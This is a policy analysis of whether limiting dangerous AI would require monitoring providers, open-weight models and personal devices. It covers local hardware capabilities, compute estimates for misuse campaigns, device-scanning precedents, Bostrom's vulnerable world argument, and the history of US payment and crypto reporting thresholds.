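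Content monitoring works best against people with few resources. Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty methods adequate against an unsophisticated user, six against a moderately capable one and three against a user with a state's resources. None is adequate against a state that runs its own models, because the state can switch off the filters and falsify the records. Someone who can retrain a model can also remove its built-in safeguards, although a provider's separate filters may still work if the model runs on the provider's system.

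### Whether oversight could stop at large providers

Barnett himself suggests a limit on how far inference monitoring has to spread. If making a model dangerous through inference scaling takes a lot of compute, only large clusters may be able to do it, and governments might already be monitoring those. Officials could then supervise only the main providers and their biggest customers.

This is plausible for dangers that need many copies of a model. Suppose a company secretly ran 100,000 copies to automate AI research, each producing 50 tokens a second. If the model had 50 billion active parameters, the copies would need 5 x 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 1,250 H100s at 40% utilization. At 10% utilization, which may be more realistic for generating text, they would need 5,000 H100s. A provider would notice a customer of either size, and both are above the limit in the November 2026 rule.

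But the chips would not have to be in one place. Ord points out that inference is much easier than training to spread across sites, because separate copies can work on separate tasks. The 1,250 H100s could be split into about 80 clusters of 16, each too small to go on MIRI's register. Ansari adds that some networks already divide a single request among computers with different owners. Somebody would still have to buy or rent the chips, so sales records and customer checks might reveal an operation that inspections of large buildings would miss.

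Monitoring only a provider's largest customers is much less effective against harms that take only a few answers, because someone who wants help making a pathogen could be one of its smallest customers. The provider could screen every request instead. Officials would then deal with only a handful of companies, but those companies would be checking what millions of people ask.

Barnett also recommends restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent computing power remotely. This would keep the chips in a few large data centers, where they would be easier to track, and reduce the need to inspect small sites. It would also put more people's work on machines where a provider may be able to monitor it. The effect on privacy would depend on whether the provider only measures how much computing power customers use or also inspects what they run.

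Monitoring that stops at providers works only while the model stays with them. Ansari notes that when people run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider meters their use, checks their identity or filters the answers.

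## Whether limits on local and open-weight AI require watching personal devices

A government that wants to limit what people do with open-weight models at home can't rely on a provider to monitor their use. It could try to stop developers from publishing dangerous models, control downloads or hardware sales, or require changes to personal devices. Only some of those device changes would be endpoint surveillance, in which the user's own device monitors what it runs or what the user does with it. Whether a government would need endpoint surveillance depends on what people can run at home and how much misuse it will tolerate.

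### What runs on a personal computer

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the computer's fast memory. The memory they need is

memory in bytes = number of parameters x bits per parameter / 8

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights. Developers often publish them with 16 bits each, but users can round them to 4 bits, usually with a small loss of quality. This shrinks a model with 30 billion parameters from 60 GB to 15 GB.

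| Hardware | Memory | Largest model that fits at 4 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card | 32 GB | 64 billion parameters |
| MacBook Pro with the most memory | 128 GB | 256 billion parameters |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 1.3 trillion parameters |

In practice the limits are lower, because the computer also needs memory for the conversation and other software. The largest open-weight models take up about 1 TB each and would each need 32 gaming cards.

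In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model that LG released in July 2025 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months before. Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks.

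Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Its estimate in October 2025 was about three months. Few people own hardware that can run these models, but many companies and universities do.

Training thresholds would not have covered all of these models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 x 10^24 FLOP to train, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-5, released five months earlier, scored 150 and took more than ten times as much compute, according to an estimate that Epoch AI calls speculative.

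Models are also improving faster than the computers people run them on. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares the best open-weight models that would fit on a 128 GB MacBook Pro in May 2024 and May 2026. The score on one widely used index rose from 10 to 47 while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months. That reads too much into the index, since a model that scores 40 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 20, but the improvement is still large.

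Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that one RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2, one of today's largest open models, in about 18 months. He runs a company that specializes in local AI, so he may be optimistic. Even if he is wrong by a year or two, a government can't assume that a capability will stay in data centers just because it first appeared there.

### Why a lower compute threshold would not separate harmful uses

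*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examines how fast models are shrinking and what people could do with the small ones. Puri, of the research institute RAND, collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard, each an average over six benchmarks. For each of five score levels, he tracked the 25th-percentile size of the models that beat it, so that one unusual model would not determine the result.

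The size needed fell at every score level. His most striking figure is a fall of about tenfold in a year for a score of 35%, but that is a modest target, since the best model on the leaderboard scored 52%. He consulted his online sources in May 2025, so the year he measured had probably ended well before the paper appeared in January 2026.

Puri then estimated how much compute someone would need to imitate past fraud and disinformation campaigns using models of up to 30 billion parameters. The campaigns included fraudulent emails to a company's staff, phone calls in a cloned voice, fake nude images, and a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted roughly 65,000 divisive tweets about Brexit. He measured the compute for each type of output on an Nvidia V100, an older data-center chip. He ran simulations with different model sizes and amounts of content, and widened the ranges tenfold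 in each direction to allow for factors he had missed that would raise or lower the compute needed.

For every campaign, much of Puri's estimated range was within the capacity of a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip. Ten V100s, which he says someone could buy second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would exceed his highest estimates. Neither chip was subject to US export controls.

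A regulator might lower the compute threshold enough to cover such campaigns. Puri tested this idea by estimating the compute for five ordinary uses of AI. The table adds an estimate for the Brexit accounts, calculated from his assumptions about the number and length of posts and the model's size, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

| Work | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a 20-person call center's calls for a day | 10^13 to 10^14 |
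| Checking a 1,000-person company's email for fraud for a day | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Writing the posts for the Brexit accounts | 10^16 to 6 x 10^17 |
| Recognizing objects during a four-hour drive by an autonomous car | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting the shapes of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training an advertising recommender once | 10^18 to 10^19 |

Puri's figures support his broader point that harmful and ordinary uses overlap in how much compute they need. They don't support his claim that all five ordinary uses need more than any of the harmful campaigns, because the call center and the email checks need less than the Brexit accounts. A threshold low enough to cover the Brexit accounts would also cover an afternoon's drive and a modest biology experiment. An H100 at 40% utilization could write all the Brexit accounts' posts in between 25 seconds and 25 minutes, so any such threshold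 would apply to nearly everyone who uses AI seriously.

The study has limits, most of which Puri acknowledges. High benchmark scores don't prove that a model is useful, and nobody has fully shown that models of this size could carry out the campaigns. But he cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In other experiments he cites, people recognized fake faces or voices only about 60% of the time.

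The estimates also cover only the computing. Puri's simulated email fraudster already has access to the company's accounts, and the Brexit campaign needed thousands of accounts to post from. Fraudsters also need a way to receive the money. Investigators are more likely to notice these steps than the computing. Puri similarly argues that a model might suggest the structure of a virus, but somebody would still need a laboratory to make it.

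Puri accepts that compute limits still help against harms that grow with scale, such as automated drone swarms and mass surveillance. But for most of the campaigns he studied, a government would have to use some other control.

### Deciding before release

Acting before a developer publishes the weights is the least intrusive option, because a rule at this stage applies to a small number of companies and requires nothing from the people who use their models. Barnett would act earlier, by preventing the training of catastrophically dangerous models.

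A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still cut off access to the model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time. A developer can't do this once it has published a model's weights.

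China's draft rules would control the models themselves by restricting exports of some advanced AI technologies. The criteria include 10^26 FLOP of compute, 2 trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models on relevant leaderboards. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the restrictions would not cover access to certain AI services through websites and apps. Public consultation on the draft ran until November 15.

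The first two criteria would not cover models that run on personal computers. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 1 TB. Kimi K2.5 took only about a seventeenth of the compute specified in the draft. The ranking could cover smaller and more efficient models, and it would adjust as the frontier advances, without an amendment. But a model that drops out of the top ten may be just as dangerous as before.

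Some supporters of open models also want checks before release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting American developers from antitrust law so they can cooperate on security. In return, the developers would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation.

Others object to restrictions even at this stage. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger is to innovation and liberty, and that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information. Restrictions could also conflict with the US Constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing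 system.

These objections deserve more weight when the evidence of danger is thin. But a government that declines to act before a model's release can't reverse that decision afterward. Its evaluators would also have to allow for improvements others make to the model after release. A developer in a country without pre-release restrictions could also publish an equally capable model.

### Downloads and hardware sales

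Once a developer has published a model, officials can ask hosting sites to remove it. This doesn't affect personal devices, but it works poorly if many people already have copies. In 2019, somebody published DeepNude, a program that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, and people downloaded it more than 95,000 times in the first week. Puri reports that new download sites appeared after the original page closed, and that copies still contribute to sexual extortion.

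Removal can still reduce casual use, since many people will not search for a program that the main sites no longer offer. It works best when only a few people have the weights. Barnett thinks authorities might then be able to stop the weights from spreading further.

A government could also require sites to identify everyone who downloads certain models. Most people on the list would be developers, students and companies with ordinary reasons for downloading them. The list might help police who already had a suspect, but it would do little to help identify who was dangerous. Monitoring internet traffic would intrude on many more people for less benefit, because a 15 GB model is smaller than many video games and its download wouldn't stand out by size.

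Barnett's proposal to restrict hardware sales to small buyers applies to AI chips. Extending it to gaming cards and laptops would also affect people who play games, edit video or design buildings. The limit would probably have to be on memory, since a slow computer can still run a model that fits in its memory. Barnett mentions a similar cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters as a response to training spread across many small sites.

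A memory limit would have the same weakness as a training threshold. As smaller models improve, the limit would have to fall to keep the same capability off personal computers. If the tenfold yearly fall that Puri measured applied to that capability, a limit of 32 GB would have to drop to 3.2 GB after one year, less memory than a typical new phone has. That rate probably won't last or apply to every capability, but even with a much slower fall, the limit would soon affect ordinary computers. It would also not affect the computers people already own.

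### Limits built into a device

Some devices restrict what their owners can do without reporting on them. Many color copiers will not reproduce banknotes, because central banks print a pattern on the notes that the machines can recognize. Companies that make printers, scanners and image-editing programs have also voluntarily adopted detection software supplied by central banks. The central banks' group behind it said the software could not track how people used their computers.

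This precedent is reassuring for privacy, but printers also provide a less reassuring one. Many color laser printers add tiny yellow dots to every page. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the dots from one line of Xerox printers and found that they recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. Unlike banknote detection, which prevents a particular act, the dots can help investigators trace any page regardless of its content.

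In February 2021, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card, with built-in software that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the card's mining speed by about half. Nvidia wanted more cards to reach gamers during a shortage, when miners were buying them up. The limit did not require the card to report its owner to Nvidia. But it did not work reliably, and it became unnecessary when Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022.

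Both cases involved a narrow target. Central banks design their own notes and can put a recognizable pattern on them, and few people have a good reason to print a convincing copy. Ethereum mining was one specific calculation. A harmful request to an AI model, however, uses the same kinds of arithmetic as a harmless one, and many games now use AI to improve their graphics. A card that slowed all AI work would interfere with its main legitimate uses.

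A device could instead block particular models. Somebody would have to decide which models to ban and keep the list up to date, and the device would have to recognize versions of those models that people have adapted. The block could work without sending any information to the government, but the device's owner would have to trust whoever maintained the list.

A stricter design would allow only approved software. Game consoles and many phones already work much like this. Extending it to all personal computers would give the company or government that approves software a great deal of power, even if it never learned what anyone ran. People who write their own programs, including most AI researchers, would need permission or special machines.

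### Devices that report what they run

A government might want evidence that a limit was working, and the device would then have to send reports. These reports would resemble the signed statements that some data-center chips can already produce about the program they are running. Barnett recommends requiring new AI chips to confirm their location securely in order to function, with no way for owners to turn this off. His proposal does not cover personal devices.

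Even a report containing only the model's name would change the relationship between a personal computer's owner and the government. A data center is a business that inspectors can visit during working hours, whereas a laptop may hold medical records, private letters and a journalist's notes. The reporting system would have to inspect enough of the laptop's software to be sure that it contained no other models. The owner would also have to trust that officials would never ask for more than the name.

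Officials who knew which model someone was running on a personal device would, as in a data center, still know little about what the person was doing with it. The model's name would be enough only if the model were so dangerous that nobody should run it. For any other model, officials would soon want to know what people were asking it.

### Scanning what people write and store

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. The phone would compare a digital fingerprint of each photo with a database of fingerprints from child protection organizations. Apple could examine the matching images only after an account had about 30, and a person would review them before the company made a report. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion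 per year.

Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected strongly. Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023, Apple itself argued that scanning for one type of content could enable bulk surveillance and create demand to search other material.

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) make the technical case against such systems in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. They argue that scanning on the device searches everyone's private property without suspicion, whereas a traditional search needs a reason to look at a particular person. They also argue that the limits on such a system are matters of policy, so whoever controls the database can add other kinds of material, and users can't easily find out. A system that checks only photos on their way to cloud storage could, with small changes, check everything on the phone. Scanning software also gives attackers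 something new to exploit.

Strong laws and independent audits, which supporters of scanning could point to, may prevent this expansion in some countries for some time. But Apple sells phones under many governments, and each of them would know the system existed.

Scanning for dangerous uses of AI would be harder than the scanning Apple planned. Apple was going to look for copies of known images, and it could wait for 30 matches because it expected offenders to have collections. A request for help with a weapon would be new text, so software would have to judge its meaning, and one request might be enough to cause harm.

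Suppose people make ten AI requests a day on each of a billion devices, and 100 of those 10 billion requests are dangerous. A scanner catches 90 of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags one in a million harmless ones. Investigators then receive about 10,090 reports a day, of which 10,000 are false. More than 99% of the people they investigate have done nothing wrong, even though the scanner is far more accurate than most software that judges the meaning of text.

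### Bostrom's argument for pervasive surveillance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for accepting surveillance on this scale in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to careful policy.

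Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Physics happens to make nuclear weapons hard to build, but nobody knew that in advance. He argues that if they had been easy to build, banning them would not have been enough, because a few people among billions would want to cause mass destruction whatever the penalty.

The danger comes from combining such a technology with what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes that people plan in secret, the world can't reliably solve its collective problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safer: restricting the technology, changing people's motives, building extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing strong global governance. He doubts that the first two would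 be enough in general, though he sees value in slowing especially dangerous technologies.

To show what effective policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. AI would screen the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious behavior. He argues that if a sufficiently destructive technology became easy to use, something close to this might be the only alternative to catastrophe. He does not propose introducing the system now, and he acknowledges that a government could use it to oppress people.

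A simple model shows why the policing would have to be so effective. Suppose N people could cause a catastrophe, each has a probability p of trying in a given year, and surveillance stops a share s of the attempts. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 - e^(-N x p x (1 - s))

If a million people are capable and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, the yearly risk without surveillance is 63%. If surveillance stops 99% of attempts, the risk falls to about 1% a year, which still adds up to 39% over 50 years. Stopping 99.9% reduces the 50-year risk to about 5%. Under these assumptions, ordinary policing would fail, and even very thorough surveillance might only delay a successful attempt.

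The argument follows from its assumptions, but it is unclear whether a model on a personal computer could be a black ball. Bostrom's example assumes that the materials are everywhere and that no defense works in time. A person who gets instructions for a pathogen from a model still needs equipment, materials and practical skill. If governments can control any of these, they can watch a few laboratories and suppliers instead of everyone's computers. The argument is much stronger if a model can cause a catastrophe through software alone, or if anyone can order laboratory work online without checks.

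Surveillance could also cause a catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that new technology could help a totalitarian government stay in power indefinitely, and that a world government would be especially dangerous because no free country would remain outside it. A system that could detect every dangerous use of a computer could also detect dissent. It would do little to restrain the officials who ran it, who might themselves have the most powerful AI models. Anyone applying Bostrom's argument has to compare the risk of totalitarianism with the risk that surveillance is meant to prevent, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

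Bostrom can reply that a government may have too little time to build such a system after a black ball appears, so it should prepare the capacity in advance. This is a serious point, because weights can spread in a day and a surveillance system would take years to build. But officials could use the capacity for lesser purposes long before any emergency, as the critics of Apple's plan feared.

Bostrom's premises also strengthen Barnett's case for acting earlier. In Bostrom's example, surveillance becomes necessary because everyone already has the dangerous knowledge. But nobody can run an AI model at home until its developer publishes the weights or loses control of them.

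### What each aim requires

Governments can reduce misuse without watching personal devices. They can ban publishing certain models or offering them commercially, and most companies will comply. They can also punish fraud, extortion and weapons development, whatever tools people used. Investigators can start from a victim, a payment or an order for laboratory materials, and a court can let them search a particular suspect's computer. Some offenders will escape, as they do with other crimes. That is tolerable for most of the campaigns Puri studied, particularly if banks, online platforms and the public also improve their defenses.

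Stopping every copy of a released model is a different task because it would require endpoint surveillance, including in other countries. DeepNude had more than 95,000 downloads in its first week. If authorities had found and deleted 99.9% of those copies, about 95 would have remained, and anyone who had one could have made more. To find the rest, officials would have needed to know what was on the personal computers and storage drives of people they had no reason to suspect.

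Even then, officials could not be sure they had found every copy. Barnett concludes that if a catastrophically dangerous model were small enough to run on unmonitored hardware, preventing its use could become "effectively impossible."

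## How US reporting thresholds for payment platforms and crypto transfers were lowered

The fourth premise of the confinement claim is that authorities leave a threshold where it is. Compute thresholds are only a few years old, so they offer little evidence on this. US rules on reporting payments have a longer record, with the oldest threshold dating from 1972. People also evade these rules much as a developer might evade a compute rule, by splitting a large amount into smaller ones.

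Since 2020, Congress and federal agencies have adopted or proposed much lower reporting thresholds for several kinds of payment, but most of these changes have not taken effect or did not last. The table compares the lowest threshold in each case with the rule in force in December 2026.

| What someone must report or record | Lowest threshold adopted or proposed since 2020 | In force in December 2026 |
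|---|---|---|
| Users' receipts through payment apps and online marketplaces | $600 a year (adopted 2021) | More than $20,000 a year and more than 200 transactions |
| Sender's details on international transfers | $250 (proposed 2020) | $3,000 |
| Transfers involving crypto wallets that people control themselves | $3,000 for records, $10,000 for reports (proposed 2020) | No special rule |
| Sales of digital assets through brokers | No general minimum (adopted 2024) | No general minimum, but decentralized platforms are exempt |
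| Cash transactions at banks and similar businesses | $200 in some border areas (adopted 2025) | More than $10,000; $1,000 in parts of Texas and New Mexico |

### Form 1099-K

Payment apps and online marketplaces, such as Venmo and eBay, file Form 1099-K with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to report what a user has received for goods and services. At first, a platform had to file only for users who received more than $20,000 in a year through more than 200 transactions. A user with 500 sales totaling $15,000 fell below the threshold, as did one with three sales totaling $30,000.

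In March 2021, Congress cut the reporting threshold for payment platforms to $600 a year and dropped the minimum number of transactions as part of the American Rescue Plan Act, a pandemic relief law. The change was due to apply to payments from the start of 2022, according to PwC's *American Rescue Plan Act lowers Form 1099K reporting threshold* (2021).

The $600 figure came from an existing rule on payments to independent contractors. Richard Neal, who chaired the House committee that writes tax law, hoped that matching the two thresholds would reduce underpayment of tax by some self-employed workers, Law360 reported. John Yarmuth, chairman of the House Budget Committee, said that the change "wasn't intended to be a revenue raiser", but Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that it would raise $8.4 billion over ten years.

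People already owed this tax, and the new threshold would have changed only what the IRS learned about their income. That information probably matters, because taxpayers misreport 63% of income when no third party reports it, according to IRS estimates cited in FairTax's *Federal stimulus bill has huge tax change for gig workers*, a repost of a news article.

But a $600 limit also covers many people who owe nothing. National Taxpayers Union's *Congress Must Act to Rein in the IRS* points out that someone could exceed it by selling used textbooks online, and people generally owe no tax on used goods they sell for less than they paid. Brady (2023) reported in *New IRS Data Still Vastly Underestimates the Increasing 1099-K Burden on Taxpayers* that in October 2023 the IRS expected 44 million forms in the next filing season, up from an earlier estimate of 16 million.

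In September 2024, the Joint Committee estimated that restoring the old threshold would cost the government an average of about $1 billion a year, or about $23 for each of 44 million forms. The cost per additional form would be somewhat higher, because some users would have received a form under the old threshold too.

House Republicans led the resistance. Their case, set out in the House Ways and Means Committee's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Eliminates Democrats Onerous IRS Reporting Requirement* (2025), relied partly on a Joint Committee finding that people making less than $200,000 would pay more than 90% of the extra tax. That is a fair point about who would bear the burden, but it doesn't show that they didn't owe the tax. Some Democrats also thought $600 was too low. Representatives Dan Kildee and Chris Pappas proposed $5,000, but Kildee withdrew the proposal in committee because Republicans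 wouldn't support it.

The $600 threshold never took effect. The IRS's *Reporting requirements* lists three notices that postponed it. The first two kept the old threshold for 2022 and 2023, and the third set $5,000 for 2024 and $2,500 for 2025 as steps toward $600.

In July 2025, Congress restored the original threshold in a budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The IRS (2025) confirmed in October that the change was retroactive. The $600 figure had originally applied to payments to contractors, and the same law raised that threshold to $2,000 (Cole, 2025, *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Changes 1099 Thresholds*).

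### Passing on the sender's details

Different rules cover money transfers between institutions. Since 1995, a bank or money transmitter that sends $3,000 or more has had to record the sender's name and address, the amount, the date, any payment instructions and the recipient's bank. It must also record the recipient's name and account number if the sender provides them. A companion rule, the Travel Rule, requires it to pass these details to the next institution in the chain. The details normally stay with the institutions, and investigators can ask for them.

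The Federal Reserve and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the Treasury that collects reports on suspicious transactions, are responsible for the $3,000 threshold. They were already reviewing it in 2006, when they published the notice *Threshold for the Requirement to Collect, Retain, and Transmit Information*.

In October 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the threshold for recording and passing on information about funds transfers from $3,000 to $250 for transfers that begin or end outside the United States. The threshold for domestic transfers would stay at $3,000. They also proposed stating explicitly that the rules cover cryptocurrency. FinCEN had already said this in its 2019 guidance, so the lower threshold was the larger change for crypto businesses.

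The agencies argued mainly that criminals and terrorists were using small international transfers (Federal Register, 2020). Part of their evidence came from suspicious activity reports, in which financial institutions describe transactions that may involve a crime. FinCEN used its own search terms and analytic methods to find reports that might concern terrorism or fentanyl. This evidence can show that some suspicious transfers are small, but not how many harmless transfers institutions would have to document for each suspicious one.

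Within a month, the American Bankers Association asked the agencies to withdraw the proposal, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Urges Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Lowering Reporting Threshold for Funds Transfers* (2020). Coin Center, which campaigns for cryptocurrency users, called it "warrantless financial surveillance" of ordinary transactions. The agencies took no further action until they withdrew the proposal on November 6, 2026. The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026) reports that they did so because more than five years had passed, the industry had changed and more public input would help. They did not concede that small transfers are harmless, and they left room for a new proposal.

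Crypto transfers of $3,000 or more remain covered. Paul Hastings' *Crypto Policy Tracker* describes an April 2026 proposal that would confirm this for payment stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to keep a steady value.

#### Wallets without a company behind them

The Travel Rule works because a transfer normally has an institution at each end. Someone who holds cryptocurrency in a self-hosted wallet controls it directly, so there may be no institution to receive the sender's details or keep a record.

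In December 2020, FinCEN proposed requiring banks and money services businesses to keep records of a customer's transactions above $3,000 with a self-hosted wallet and to report those above $10,000 to FinCEN. They would have added up transactions over 24 hours to apply the higher limit. National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* (2026) points out that institutions would have had to identify people with whom they had no relationship. Data centers face a similar problem under the November 2026 rule on rented chips when their customer is a reseller.

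The proposed rule kept the dollar amounts of older rules but would have applied them to a kind of transaction those rules had not covered. The crypto industry sent thousands of comments, and officials extended the comment period past the end of President Trump's first term. CoinDesk's *R.I.P. Unhosted Wallet Rule* (2024) describes an official withdrawal in August 2024, but FinCEN did not issue its withdrawal notice until October 5, 2026.

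FinCEN withdrew another proposal the same day. It would have required reports on international crypto "mixing" of any amount. Mixing hides where funds come from, and the proposal's definition included using a wallet only once, which some people do for ordinary privacy. Coinbase, a large crypto exchange, had warned that institutions would file bulk reports on transactions nobody suspected. According to The Block's *Treasury withdraws crypto mixing rule* (2026), FinCEN acknowledged the possible "chilling effect on legitimate activity" but said that it still believed criminals used mixers and that it might act later. Financiarul's *FinCEN renunță la propunerea de raportare a tranzacțiilor* (2026) reports that Coin Center's director, Peter Van Valkenburgh, warned that the legal power to write similar rules remains.

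#### Turning records into reports

An authority can also extend monitoring without changing the threshold. In January 2026, FinCEN ordered banks and money transmitters in two Minnesota counties to report certain international transfers of $3,000 or more, as part of an investigation into fraud in child nutrition programs. National Law Review's *FinCEN Order on Suspected Minnesota Fraud Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the businesses didn't have to collect anything new, because they already kept the information under the 1995 rule. They now had to send it to the government.

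The order was temporary, with a reporting period from February to August, and it covered a small area, but it was easy to impose because the records already existed. Similarly, if a cloud company had to record customers' chip use for its own files, officials could order it to send them those records without changing the threshold.

### Tax reports on digital assets

Congress had more success in extending tax reporting to crypto. Its 2021 infrastructure law changed two reporting duties.

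One US rule requires businesses such as car dealers to report receiving more than $10,000 in cash and to identify the payer. A 2021 law added digital assets to the definition of cash starting in 2024, so the same threshold would cover more payments. In January 2024, however, the IRS told businesses they need not count digital assets until it issued regulations.

The second change requires brokers to report customers' sales of digital assets, as stockbrokers already do for shares. Form 1099-DA is used for sales from January 2025. For sales from 2026, brokers must also report what the customer originally paid for certain assets. There is no general dollar minimum, but a few kinds of transaction have one. For example, a broker can skip the detailed reports for some stablecoin sales if a customer's total from such sales is $10,000 or less for the year.

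Form 1099-DA therefore covers much smaller amounts than Form 1099-K. A platform does not have to report a seller who made $15,000 from handmade furniture, but a crypto exchange must usually report a customer who sold $50 of Bitcoin. One reason is that a tax authority needs records of individual sales to calculate a gain or loss. Brokers also have customer accounts already, so the reports require less new information than the wallet proposal did.

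Decentralized platforms don't fit this arrangement because people trade on them through shared software, and often no company holds the customer's assets or knows who the customer is. In December 2024, the IRS issued a rule that treated operators of some websites and apps used to reach this software as brokers and required them to report sales starting in 2027. Congress repealed the rule, and President Trump signed the repeal in April 2025. Because of the procedure Congress used, the IRS can't issue substantially the same rule again without new legislation.

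Brokers that hold customers' assets still have to report, but a person who wants to avoid the reports can use software that no provider controls. Oversight of AI that stops at large providers would leave a similar gap. Congress accepted the gap in tax reporting, where missing someone usually means some tax goes unpaid.

### How inflation lowered the $10,000 threshold

The oldest of these thresholds fell without anyone proposing to lower it. In 1972, the Treasury required financial institutions to report cash transactions above $10,000, and the number has never changed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation. Expressed in 1972 dollars, the 2023 threshold was therefore worth

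$10,000 x (10,000 / 72,880) = about $1,370

The reporting threshold fell by 86% in 51 years, from the price of several new cars to the price of one used car.

GAO found that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have reduced the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Over the decades, Congress and the Treasury also extended the reporting duty to more kinds of businesses and required more information in each report.

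The same effect acts on a fixed compute threshold, but much faster. Inflation has averaged about 4% a year since 1972, which halves the real value of a dollar threshold in 18 years, whereas the price of a given training run halves in about two.

#### What investigators did with the reports

Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports from fiscal year 2014 through 2023. GAO found that law enforcement agencies opened roughly 9 million of them, about 5.4%, through FinCEN's search system during that time. Some agencies also download the data into their own systems. In 2023, agencies using either route opened less than 3% of the reports filed over the previous decade.

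The other reports may still have been useful, because investigators search the database when they have a name, and nobody can know in advance which name they will need. Many agencies told GAO in an earlier review that cash reports were an important source. The reports may also deter some criminals from using banks, which a count of opened files can't measure.

But GAO concluded that FinCEN could cut the number of unused reports, for example by adjusting the threshold, without making the system less useful to investigators. FinCEN agreed with the recommendations. Congress had already ordered the Treasury to review the cash thresholds by January 2022, yet the general limit was still $10,000 in late 2026.

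A bill before Congress, the STREAMLINE Act, would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to Congress.wiki's *STREAMLINE Act*. That is still less than half of what GAO calculated for 2023, but the adjustments would keep inflation from reducing the threshold's real value much further.

### Structuring

Structuring means splitting a payment to stay under a reporting limit. Someone with $50,000 in cash could deposit $10,000 on each of five days and never exceed the daily limit. Doing this to avoid the report is a crime in the United States, even if the person earned the money legally.

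Structuring gives officials a reason to lower a threshold, because a lower limit makes splitting payments more work. With a limit of $200, the same $50,000 would take 250 payments. But a lower limit also covers far more people who aren't splitting payments, and a determined criminal can recruit helpers to make the extra ones.

In 1987, the Treasury required institutions to add up a person's cash transactions over a business day and file a report if they knew that the total exceeded $10,000. The threshold stayed the same, but institutions had to pay attention to transactions below it to know when to combine them. GAO reported that filers sometimes found the requirement unclear, and some law enforcement agencies said that large combined reports on unrelated people didn't help them.

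The 2026 rule on rented chips takes the same approach by adding up a customer's capacity across linked data centers. This reduces the need for a lower limit, but someone still has to track the smaller amounts.

Institutions must also file a suspicious activity report if a customer appears to be structuring. Anthony (2026) told Congress in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* that transactions below the $10,000 threshold are among the most common reasons for these reports. Terrorism accounts for 0.013% of the reports and human trafficking for 0.04%. Anthony works at the Cato Institute, which opposes much of this reporting, and a bank clerk who sees a cash deposit can rarely tell what crime is behind it. His figures still show how a reporting threshold can make payments below it look suspicious.

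### The $200 border order

FinCEN can bypass the national threshold with a geographic targeting order, which imposes extra duties in a particular area for up to 180 days. In March 2025, it used one to look for Mexican drug cartels' money, requiring money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions above $200. These businesses cash checks, exchange currency and send money abroad, often for people without bank accounts.

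The order cut the threshold by 98% in the places it covered. McGuireWoods' *FinCEN Narrows Focus on Southwest Border* (2025) notes that the separate threshold for suspicious activity reports remained at $2,000. The threshold for reporting customers a shop had no reason to suspect was therefore $200, a tenth of the threshold for suspicious ones.

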